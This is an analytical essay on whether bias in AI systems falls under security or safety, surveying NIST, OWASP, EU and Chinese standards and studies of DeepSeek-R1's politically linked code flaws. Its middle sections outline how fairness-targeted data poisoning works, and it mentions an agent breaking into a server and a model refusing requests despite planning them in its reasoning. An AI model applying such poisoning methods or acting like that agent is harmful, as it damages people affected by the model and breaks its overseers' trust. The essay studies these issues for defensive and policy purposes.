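The dialect case depends on a broad idea of harm. The older engineering definition of safety concerns injury and damage, so under it a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding someone may have no safety problem, and it would have no security problem either.

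A model might repeat a state's narratives for at least three reasons, and a user who asks about a war gets the same answer in each case. The state might have flooded the web with articles, hoping developers would collect them, which is an attack on the training data. The model might have picked up the slant from ordinary newspapers, which is an accident. Or the developer might have trained the slant in deliberately, perhaps to comply with local law. Like the case of the employer who rejects older applicants, this is neither an accident nor an attack on the system.

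Whether the agent's break-in counts as a security problem depends on whose system the investigator is considering. For the server's owner, it is a security problem regardless of who or what the intruder was. For the developer, it looks like a safety failure, because the agent did something nobody asked it to do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explicitly limits security to malicious actors "other than the model itself". Some researchers do treat a model as a possible adversary, and they would call the break-in a security problem for the developer as well.

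### When nobody knows the cause

The attacker test sorts failures by cause, which is often the last thing anyone learns about them. An auditor with paired resumes can find a 10-point gap in an afternoon. To learn whether a contractor planted it, the auditor could need the training data, records of who changed it and perhaps an admission from the contractor. An outside auditor is unlikely to get any of these. Until the cause is known, the test places the gap in neither field, even though it is clearly harmful.

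Public records of AI failures have the same problem. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 for incidents that met four conditions. Each had to be a real event, involve deliberate exploitation, cause demonstrable harm and depend on a weakness in an AI component. Only six incidents met all four conditions, and another 27 met three fully and one in part. Eight more could not be classified because the records lacked detail. Tuovinen and Halunen think the damage from such attacks was probably still small, but they suspect that victims hid some incidents and that the search keywords missed others. The search is now three years old, so it is weak evidence of how common attacks have become.

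People may disagree about motive even when they know the facts. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon posting offensive messages. Tuovinen and Halunen include Tay among their six clear cases, because trolls set out to provoke it. Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate a grey area, in which casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Both descriptions seem fair, but under the attacker test they can't both be right.

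A company sued over a biased model would presumably also prefer to attribute the harm to an attack, because that could limit its liability. Qi and colleagues note that, in the United States, a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes, but might not be if it followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The law here is unsettled.

Some researchers do not sort cases into security and safety. In their study of software developers, Gao and colleagues count both accidents and attacks as "AI failures", so they could analyse 874 reported incidents without first establishing anyone's intentions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which examines rules for AI agents, also does not use the definitions as a filter. The same rule can serve security or safety, depending on the risk someone has in mind. For example, a rule that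 an agent may never refund more than the customer paid would stop both an honest mistake and a fraud.

### Security as one value among several

Tuovinen and Halunen do not think more security is always better, though definitions of this kind can make it sound that way. They begin with an earlier review that distilled 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines into eleven principles, including fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. Security appeared mainly as a means of protecting privacy and preventing harm, not as one of the eleven principles. Tuovinen and Halunen argue that it also supports fairness, since it guards against planted bias.

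Security can also conflict with the principles it is supposed to serve. Methods that explain a model's decisions help people challenge those decisions, but they can also help attackers degrade the model or extract sensitive information from it. Tuovinen and Halunen regard this as a reason to defend explainable systems more carefully, not to give up on explanations.

Other conflicts are harder to solve with engineering because the attacker may be in the right, like the residents who misled Waze. People can wear specially printed glasses or put stickers on a hat to confuse facial recognition and avoid being tracked. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images so that models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things, which is technically data poisoning.

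The same question arises when applicants exploit a hiring model's bias. An applicant with a distinctively Black name might discover that the model prefers White names and apply under her initials. Under the attacker test, she is the adversary because she used a weakness to change the model's output, but whether anyone should stop her is a question about fairness. If a security team responded by requiring full names, it would defend the system but restore the discrimination.

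### A field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition would not sort harms by cause, at least within safety, so work on bias belongs there whether the bias comes from old data or a vengeful contractor. They reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophic risks from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

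They argue that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. A field that studied only bomb-making instructions would miss that connection. They also argue that a narrow definition leads people to overlook useful research and leaves some experts out of policy discussions. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

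This second argument has a weak step, because a broad definition of safety wouldn't make anyone choose projects by how much harm they would prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an imagined research community that chooses purely on that basis with communities that automatically favour catastrophes or engineering, and the first naturally comes out ahead. But a funder could accept that bias is a safety problem and still spend its whole budget on preventing bioweapons attacks.

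Their definition also has limits, which they acknowledge. Questions about power, legitimacy and justice are not always about preventing harm. Even if AI security included bias, whether a machine should reject job applicants at all would remain partly an ethical question.

Defenders of the attacker test can reply that different causes need different repairs. If old decisions biased the hiring model, the employer can rebalance its data and retrain. If the contractor biased it, retraining on new data from the same unguarded source gives him another chance to interfere. The employer needs to find out how he got in and block his access. Unlike prejudiced records, an attacker also adapts to new defences.

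The distinction also helps people judge defences fairly. Safety training and content filters reduce accidental harm, although Qi and colleagues note that a determined attacker can get past most of them. Sceptics sometimes take this weakness as proof that the measures don't work. Someone who asked only whether the model was "safe" would have to call the same filter both a success and a failure.

Zhao gives an example of what reviewers can miss when one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. A carmaker claims that its self-driving car has a protection against every hazard it has identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by covertly installing a software update that changes what the car's sensors register as an obstacle. Reviewers who think only in terms of *anquan* might ask for a longer list of hazards and never ask who can sign an update. Zhao wants safety and security analysis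 to inform each other, but thinks engineers have to separate them first.

Lin and colleagues similarly warn that blurred terms dilute research. The AI Vulnerability Database, one of six databases that Tuovinen and Halunen searched, provides some evidence of this. It defined a vulnerability so broadly that it included ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about which words to use. Despite this breadth, it had fewer than 50 entries, one of which contained only placeholder text. Poor upkeep probably explains much of this, so the database is weak evidence against broad definitions in general. But it would have been little help to someone looking for weaknesses that attackers had exploited.

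These are good reasons to keep separate tools and separate experts, but weaker reasons for a security team to ignore a 10-point gap just because nobody has shown that an attacker caused it. The employer could measure the gap, trace the data, and then choose a repair. If it uses the attacker test to decide whether anyone should look, it may never discover the contractor.

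## Where standards and risk lists place bias

People who secure AI systems usually work from lists. A security team checks a product against a catalogue of known weaknesses, and an auditor asks for evidence on each item of a standard. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether to include bias, which heading to put it under, and what action to require.

The best-known list in computer security is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses managed by the American non-profit MITRE. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the CVE definition of a vulnerability, which requires that someone can exploit the weakness and that the result damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of "the affected component or components". A hiring model with a 10-point gap between equally qualified groups may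 meet neither condition, because the gap does harm without anyone exploiting it and the harm is to applicants rather than components.

Cattell and colleagues conclude that many important reports of bias may not count as vulnerabilities. They prefer the wider term "flaw", which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that a model's designers have set. This would cover a bias the employer didn't want, but it might not cover a model the employer deliberately uses to reject older applicants, because that model does what its designers intended.

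### Separate entries in the American standards

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a general guide to the harms AI can cause that companies may choose to follow. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair with harmful bias managed" as separate items.

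Each characteristic leads to numbered tasks. Under item 2.7 of the framework's "Measure" function, an organisation should evaluate the security and resilience of its system and document the results. Under item 2.11, it should do the same for fairness and bias, whether or not an attacker is involved. Neither item sets a pass mark. An employer could satisfy item 2.11 by measuring and documenting its 10-point gap, although under other parts of the framework it should also respond to the risks it finds.

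NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI also separates bias from information security. It has twelve risk categories, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, a guide from FINOS, a foundation for open-source finance software. One category covers harmful bias and homogenisation (the tendency of models to make everybody's output alike), and another covers information security.

The future of the fairness items is uncertain. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Bias is not on that list, but an editor could easily decide that fairness between groups comes under diversity and inclusion. The White House also objected to "ideological bias" in models, which is a different complaint. NIST describes the revision as in progress. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance blog's guide from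 March, points out that item 2.11 remains in the framework and that financial regulators still care about discriminatory outcomes.

NIST's guide to attacks on AI has a much narrower scope. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which the attack happens. They acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but leave those failures out. The guide therefore covers the contractor who slipped doctored records into the training data, under data poisoning, but not the managers whose honest records were prejudiced.

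In their guide, Vassilev and colleagues list "Misaligned Outputs", which sounds like a safety problem, among violations of a generative model's integrity, next to poisoning and prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions in the text a model reads). Since these are all attacks, the entry presumably covers misalignment that an attacker causes. It would exclude a model that develops the wrong goals in ordinary training because, as with the prejudiced hiring model, there is no attacker.

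The guide returns to fairness in its discussion of trade-offs. A model optimised to resist attacks may become less accurate and treat groups less equally. A team that carefully follows the catalogue of attacks and adopts the recommended defences could therefore widen a gap between groups that the catalogue doesn't require it to measure.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on AI agents, open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey traces the new term to an executive order of 29 September, which leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

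Another NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and stopping attacks that use AI. According to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*, the profile complements the general framework, which handles bias and fairness. This works if a bank uses both documents, but a bank that gives its AI team only the cyber profile might never assign anyone to fairness.

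NIST draws the line differently for incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, covers attacks together with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. This makes sense because responders often don't know what caused an incident. NIST expects to update its cybersecurity guidelines on incident response. If the update keeps the workshop's scope, a security document would cover some harms that involve no attacker, possibly including those caused by a biased hiring model.

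### OWASP and the words "when not under attack"

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a volunteer organisation whose lists of software weaknesses many security teams use. The *AI Security Overview* from OWASP's AI Exchange divides trustworthy AI into four responsibilities: responsible use, standard performance, standard impartiality and security. "Standard" refers to how the system behaves when it is not under attack. Impartiality means not discriminating between protected groups, such as those defined by ethnicity or gender.

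The OWASP AI Exchange puts standard correctness outside security and assigns responsibility for it to data and model engineers. It also defines bias as any systematic error and separates it from impartiality. For example, a program that always predicts a financial index 10 points too high is biased in this sense without being partial.

Under this scheme, the hiring model creates three tasks. Someone has to decide whether to use AI for hiring at all, with proper bias tests and meaningful human review. Someone else has to check that the model treats groups equally in normal use. The security team has to stop people from tampering with it. The OWASP AI Exchange advises security staff to learn security first and then expand into subjects such as bias, where their instinct for what can go wrong may help colleagues. This is sensible advice for a company that has such colleagues, but a small employer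 that buys a screening tool may have a security contractor and nobody responsible for impartiality.

In practice, OWASP's boundary is less strict than its definitions. When the OWASP AI Exchange matches its controls to British and American guidelines for secure AI, it includes testing for unwanted bias under the step on monitoring a system's behaviour. A security team has good reason to run that test, since a new gap between groups could be the first sign of poisoned data. The test would find both the contractor's work and the managers' prejudice.

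OWASP also publishes a top ten list of security risks for language models. The OWASP AI Exchange links models' tendency to be wrong and to hallucinate with the list's seventh entry, misinformation. OWASP therefore includes one kind of ordinary error in a security list while placing unequal errors between groups outside the scope of security. The attacker test cannot explain this difference, because a model can also hallucinate with no attacker present.

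Other OWASP documents cover bias more fully. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* distinguishes risks to AI, such as attacks, from risks by AI, such as threats to fairness, and says organisations should manage both. It also says they should ask, before starting a project, whether they can sufficiently reduce unwanted bias against protected groups. OWASP's testing guide includes fairness assessments, according to ICT Frame's *OWASP Unveils AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. Two teams could therefore both claim to follow OWASP even if only one had tested for discrimination.

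### Lists that include both

The AI Vulnerability Database, which Tuovinen and Halunen found thinly populated, sorts its entries under three headings: security, ethics and performance. It places data poisoning under security, unfairness to groups or individuals under ethics, and safety under performance. An entry can have several labels, so an investigator could file the contractor's planted gap under both security and ethics. The database only records problems and does not require anyone to fix them.

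MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. Its entries on impact include "external harms", which it divides into financial, reputational, societal and user harm, along with the theft of intellectual property. Societal harm can affect the general public or a vulnerable group, and the example in ATLAS is children who see vulgar content. Discrimination that an attacker deliberately planted in a model would fit this entry, but the same discrimination learned from old data would not, because ATLAS describes what adversaries do. A list can therefore include a harm without covering every cause of it.

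ETSI, a European standards organisation, took a looser approach in its 2020 problem statement on securing AI. Most of the document covers confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage of machine learning, but it also discusses bias, ethics and explainability as broader challenges. It can make security engineers aware of these problems, but as an informative report it contains no requirements, so it does not oblige them to measure or reduce bias.

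### China's compulsory test

Zhao's complaint about *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, applies in practice to China's rules for generative AI. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. English translators render the *anquan* in its title as either "security" or "safety". A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

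An appendix to the 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, terrorism and ethnic hatred. The second has nine kinds of discriminatory content, on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation and health. The other three cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Discrimination is therefore fully part of *anquan*, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

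The document is not a law. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people, and those providers have to file with the authorities. The 2024 document sets out how to do the assessment, so for them it was compulsory in practice. These are its main tests:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
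|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of all 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

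The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, including at least 50 for each political and discrimination risk. It then draws a random sample and checks the answers by hand, with keywords, and with a model trained to classify content. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check.

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The model has to answer at least 95% of a sample of legitimate questions, including questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and about gender, age and health.

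No other standard here has such a specific duty on discriminatory content, but the test has a weakness as a fairness measure because its pass mark applies to all the risks together. In a bank of the minimum size, the nine discrimination risks need 450 of the 2,000 questions, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 225 of them. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers in total. If all 100 were discriminatory, the model would fail about 44% of the discrimination questions and still pass.

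The test also evaluates answers one at a time. It can catch a model that insults older workers but would probably miss one that rejects them slightly more often, since each rejection looks harmless and the gap appears only when someone compares many decisions. Karvonen and Marks found the same difficulty when models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices.

The political rules make it harder to present the Chinese approach as a model for bringing bias into security. A system that repeats the state's account of events is ideologically biased in the sense used here, but a system that contradicts that account may fail the assessment. The same test therefore discourages discrimination between groups and rewards a political slant. The discrimination rules can still be useful, but once "security" includes acceptable content, much depends on who decides what is acceptable.

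### Two duties in one European law

The European Union's AI Act separates bias from cybersecurity but requires work on both. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to address them. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if they cannot detect or correct a bias any other way.

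Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a system to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its behaviour, and it explicitly mentions data poisoning. It also addresses bias in systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become data for further learning, as would happen with a hiring model that learned from its own rejections.

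Article 10 applies whether the contractor planted the gap or the managers' prejudice caused it, but the cybersecurity rule applies only if the contractor planted it. The employer's supplier has to look for the gap before anyone knows its cause, and a breach of that duty can cost it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring software.

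The technical standards that will fill in the Act's details cover bias and security separately. OWASP's volunteers contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the draft standard on cybersecurity, according to the OWASP AI Exchange. Another draft, prEN 18283, covers bias. OWASP's narrow definition of security is therefore less of a problem here than it would be in a country without a separate standard on bias.

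### The argument over the European code

The Act has other rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. One of its three chapters is called "Safety and Security".

The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including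 risks to fundamental rights, but each company first decides for itself whether such a risk exists and is systemic.

Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected to the change in the third draft. The Act's text supported them in one respect, since its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and its introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. The critics also feared that companies would skip whatever the code made optional.

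Defenders of the shorter list can argue that discrimination fails another part of the same definition, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in Gao and colleagues' hiring study, and much simpler software has discriminated for decades. Defenders can add that Article 10 already covers hiring systems and that discrimination in employment is illegal whatever tool the employer uses.

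This argument is reasonable for hiring software but weaker for the model underneath it. If thousands of products rely on one model, they can all inherit its bias. Article 10 puts its duty mainly on the company that makes the hiring product, which may never see the data that trained the underlying model. The model's developer is much better placed to find the cause of the bias, but under the final code it does not have to assess discrimination unless it first identifies discrimination as a systemic risk.

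### Company frameworks

The leading AI companies also write their own lists, in frontier safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. For example, if a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company might tighten security or delay the release.

*Whose Safety?* describes these frameworks as converging on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model could perform much worse for one racial group, or put Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment, without setting off any safeguard. The company might still test for such problems outside the framework, but the results won't stop a release the way a dangerous score on a weapons test could.

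A practical reason for the omission is that the triggers are thresholds of ability, which work best for dangers that grow as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models showed that discrimination does not follow that pattern. A useful trigger for bias would have to be a measured difference between groups, and the company would have to say how large a difference is too large. Tramèr and colleagues faced the same question when they tried to treat bias as a bug.

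Two companies included discrimination anyway. According to *Whose Safety?*, NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Because the framework specifies "unlawful" discrimination, engineers can rely on existing law for the hardest part of the judgement instead of inventing a standard of fairness. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. That description fits the hiring model trained on prejudiced decisions, which harms applicants without an attacker being involved.

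## Model failures that fit both descriptions

Most of these lists put bias and attacks under separate headings, but some failures belong under both. For instance, an attacker can try to make a model unfair, and a model's political slant might make the software it writes easier to break into.

### Attacks whose goal is bias

The contractor who poisoned the hiring model's training data was imaginary, but researchers have worked out how someone like him could choose the most damaging records. Researchers had mostly designed earlier poisoning attacks to make models less accurate. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) designed one that makes a model treat groups less equally, ideally with little loss of accuracy.

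The attack is one optimisation problem inside another:

the attacker: choose P to maximise gap(θ\*)

the victim: θ\* = the θ that minimises training error on C + P

Here C is the clean training data, P is the attacker's set of fake records, θ is the model's settings, and the gap is the difference in how the model treats two groups. The victim trains the model normally, which produces θ\*. The attacker can't set θ\* directly, so he must predict how each fake record will change it. Solans and colleagues start from a real record with its label reversed, for example from "hire" to "reject". They calculate how a small change to that record would alter the trained model, and therefore the gap. They then make the change that widens the gap most, and repeat until further changes make almost no difference.

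Their measure of unfairness is the share of the disadvantaged group who get a favorable decision divided by the share of the advantaged group who do. US employment regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable value. A hiring model that calls back 20% of the disadvantaged group and 30% of the advantaged group scores 0.67, so it would fall below that threshold even without an attack.

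Such an attack can be hard to notice when the group it harms is small. Suppose a company tests a model on 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, before and after an attack:

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after | 92% | 60% | 88.8% |

The model used to be right about 810 people in the majority and 90 in the minority, or 900 out of 1,000. Now it is right about 828 and 60, or 888 out of 1,000. Mistakes about the minority have quadrupled, from 10 to 40, but a company that checks only overall accuracy sees a drop of 1.2 percentage points and might attribute it to chance.

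Solans and colleagues tried the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, that records who was rearrested within two years. The attack widened the gap between groups in both datasets, with a more modest loss of accuracy. An attacker who could not see the victim's model could develop the attack on a substitute model, but once the fake records exceeded about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply. The attack also had much less effect on decision trees and random forests than on models similar to the one it was designed for.

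In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) found that a conventional attack on accuracy did far less damage to fairness than attacks designed to target it. They tested this on three datasets, covering credit, reoffending and drug use, with gender as the protected characteristic. A security team that tests only whether an attacker can make its model less accurate may therefore learn little about whether an attacker can make it unfair.

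One of the attacks that Mehrabi and colleagues designed needs no complicated calculation. The attacker picks a real person from the disadvantaged group who has a good outcome, and adds fake people from the same group with nearly identical details and bad outcomes. He does the reverse for the advantaged group. The model then learns to draw its line between yes and no in a different place for each group. Another of their attacks has a dial, λ, that sets how much the attacker cares about fairness relative to accuracy:

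attacker's goal = damage to accuracy + λ × damage to fairness

Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that some attackers might bias a model to profit from its loan decisions, and that others might make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency. The second kind of attacker is counting on somebody to run a fairness test and publish the result.

The most recent of these attacks is much stronger but also easier to notice. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tested theirs on versions of the same three datasets with four types of model. When they added as many fake records as there were real ones, the gap between men's and women's positive-decision rates grew by 11 to 79 percentage points. In four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the model got the worst possible score on a second measure, because among people with the same true outcome, everyone of one gender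 got a positive decision and everyone of the other got a negative one. But accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and an employer would presumably notice a loss of 40 points. The smallest loss of accuracy came with the smallest increase in the gap.

All three studies used small tables of data and simple models, so they provide little evidence about large language models. They show that bias can be an attacker's goal, which would count as a security failure under the attacker test. But their attackers are hypothetical, and the studies do not show that anyone has pursued this goal outside a laboratory.

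The same mathematics, with the sign of the goal reversed, can also reduce bias. Solans and colleagues point to work on "antidote" records, which people add to training data to make a model fairer, and cite the protective technologies that Kulynych and colleagues proposed as one example. A defence that blocked every outsider from influencing the data would prevent them from reducing bias as well as increasing it.

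### Defences that protect some people less

Security can also be unequal without anyone intending it. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on patient records from an HIV clinic, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

A simple version of the attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model gets it right, because models usually do better on records they were trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right about everyone in its training data, but about only 90% of new people from a majority and 60% of new people from a minority. The attacker tests equal numbers of people who were and were not in the data. For the majority, the attacker guesses correctly for everyone who was in the data and for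 the 10% of new people the model gets wrong. That is 55% of guesses, slightly better than chance. For the minority, the model gets 40% of new people wrong, so the attacker is right 70% of the time. A model that is less accurate on new people from one group can therefore make it easier to tell who in that group was in the training data.

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. A large group's patterns survive the noise more easily because many records repeat them, while a small group's patterns may be lost. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported the resulting disparity in a 2019 paper, "Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy", which Mehrabi and colleagues cite. Members of a minority may have the most to gain from the privacy protection and also lose the most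 accuracy because of it.

NIST warns in its guide to attacks on AI that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that an attacker might use, can have a similar drawback. Poisoning also harms some subgroups more easily than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines why, with uses such as malware detection and spam filtering in mind. These subgroups need not be groups of people, so the unevenness is a security problem even where nobody has a claim to equal treatment.

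A model's restrictions can also differ between languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared English and Chinese answers to questions sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Of eight models that answered factually in English, six refused or steered the conversation elsewhere when asked in Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only outright refusals would miss most of that difference.

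Small tests of this kind can mislead. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* also screened 46 models. With only eight prompts, eight of the models seemed to censor questions about the West more than questions about China. The pattern disappeared with 32 prompts.

These studies measure political restrictions, which are a form of ideological bias. They don't establish whether a model is equally good at refusing to help a fraudster in both languages. A safeguard that developers trained and tested mainly in English could easily be weaker in other languages, leaving their speakers with less protection. Both a security team and a fairness team would have reason to measure that.

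### A political slant that may weaken code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that ideological bias could cause security defects. The American cybersecurity company tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence of background saying whom the code was for. These details were irrelevant to the task, so an unbiased model should have written equally secure code every time.

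Without any such details, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the model was told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. In another test, the researchers asked the model for a website for Uyghurs, and it built a working one with a sign-up form and an admin page. But the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the admin page and see the users' data. A website for football fans also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

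The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Its reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, but its answer was a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from the model and not from a filter around it.

CrowdStrike's researchers doubt that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. They suggest that training it to follow China's political rules may have taught it negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", and that these associations may have made its code less secure. That is plausible, but the researchers say they don't have enough information to test it.

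Earlier results from the same company appeared in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarised a *Washington Post* report that DeepSeek's code for the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have. This example is hard to interpret, because a model from any country might have learned to be unhelpful to terrorists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) included the findings in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, in an entry titled *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which describes them as both bias and a risk from insecure code.

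#### How good is the evidence?

Tibet is the only individual political trigger for which CrowdStrike gives a vulnerability rate. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked out its most striking results, and assumes that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan organisations were lower.

A rough calculation supports his suspicion. CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times, so the Tibet figure comes from 250 responses. If the baseline also came from 250, and the responses were independent, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about one comparison in 70. The company tested 121 combinations of background details, so one or two would probably show such an increase even if the details made no difference. CrowdStrike does say that several triggers, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically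 significant effects, which would be better evidence than one extreme case. But it doesn't give their rates or explain how it tested for significance.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Code for industrial equipment might be worse wherever the equipment is. The researchers' list of details includes "an industrial control system" and "based in the USA", so they could have made a fairer comparison, but they did not publish one.

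*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when a request is less clear, complete or consistent, even if it doesn't involve politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, also affect how often code is insecure. An irrelevant phrase might therefore change the results simply because it is there.

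Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. Its agreement with a human was reasonable, at 91% of a sample of 85 responses, but its errors are about as common as the effect being measured. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. A bigger worry is that the word "Uyghur", which often appears in code for a Uyghur website, may have affected the model's judgments.

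One attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce its result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes tests of two of the triggers against a control. The first test used 20 tasks with five responses each, and the second replaced the five-point vulnerability score with yes-or-no questions. Neither showed a noticeable difference. In a third test, the triggers did not seem to make the model worse at programming in general. The last used 282 samples from an existing security test, with a conventional code scanner instead of an AI judge, and also showed no noticeable difference.

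This is a useful warning but not a refutation. A hundred responses per trigger are too few to detect an 8-point difference reliably. In at least one of the tests, the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. gersonkroiz admits they have no security background and notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

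Results may also depend on which copy of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. The study did not test code, but it suggests that two teams reporting tests of "DeepSeek-R1" may have tested different versions.

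Other kinds of bias may not affect code in this way. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user as one of 18 people who differed in nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs from two other models. The descriptions often showed up in the models' answers, for instance as a greeting in the user's supposed language. With the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct 1.54 percentage points less often on average, while those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were correct more often. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern, but the tasks were programming puzzles, which offer fewer chances to make a security mistake than a website with passwords does.

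DeepSeek-R1 quite possibly wrote less secure code for people the Chinese government dislikes, but the public evidence is weak. The model is also nearly two years old, and these results may not apply to its successors.

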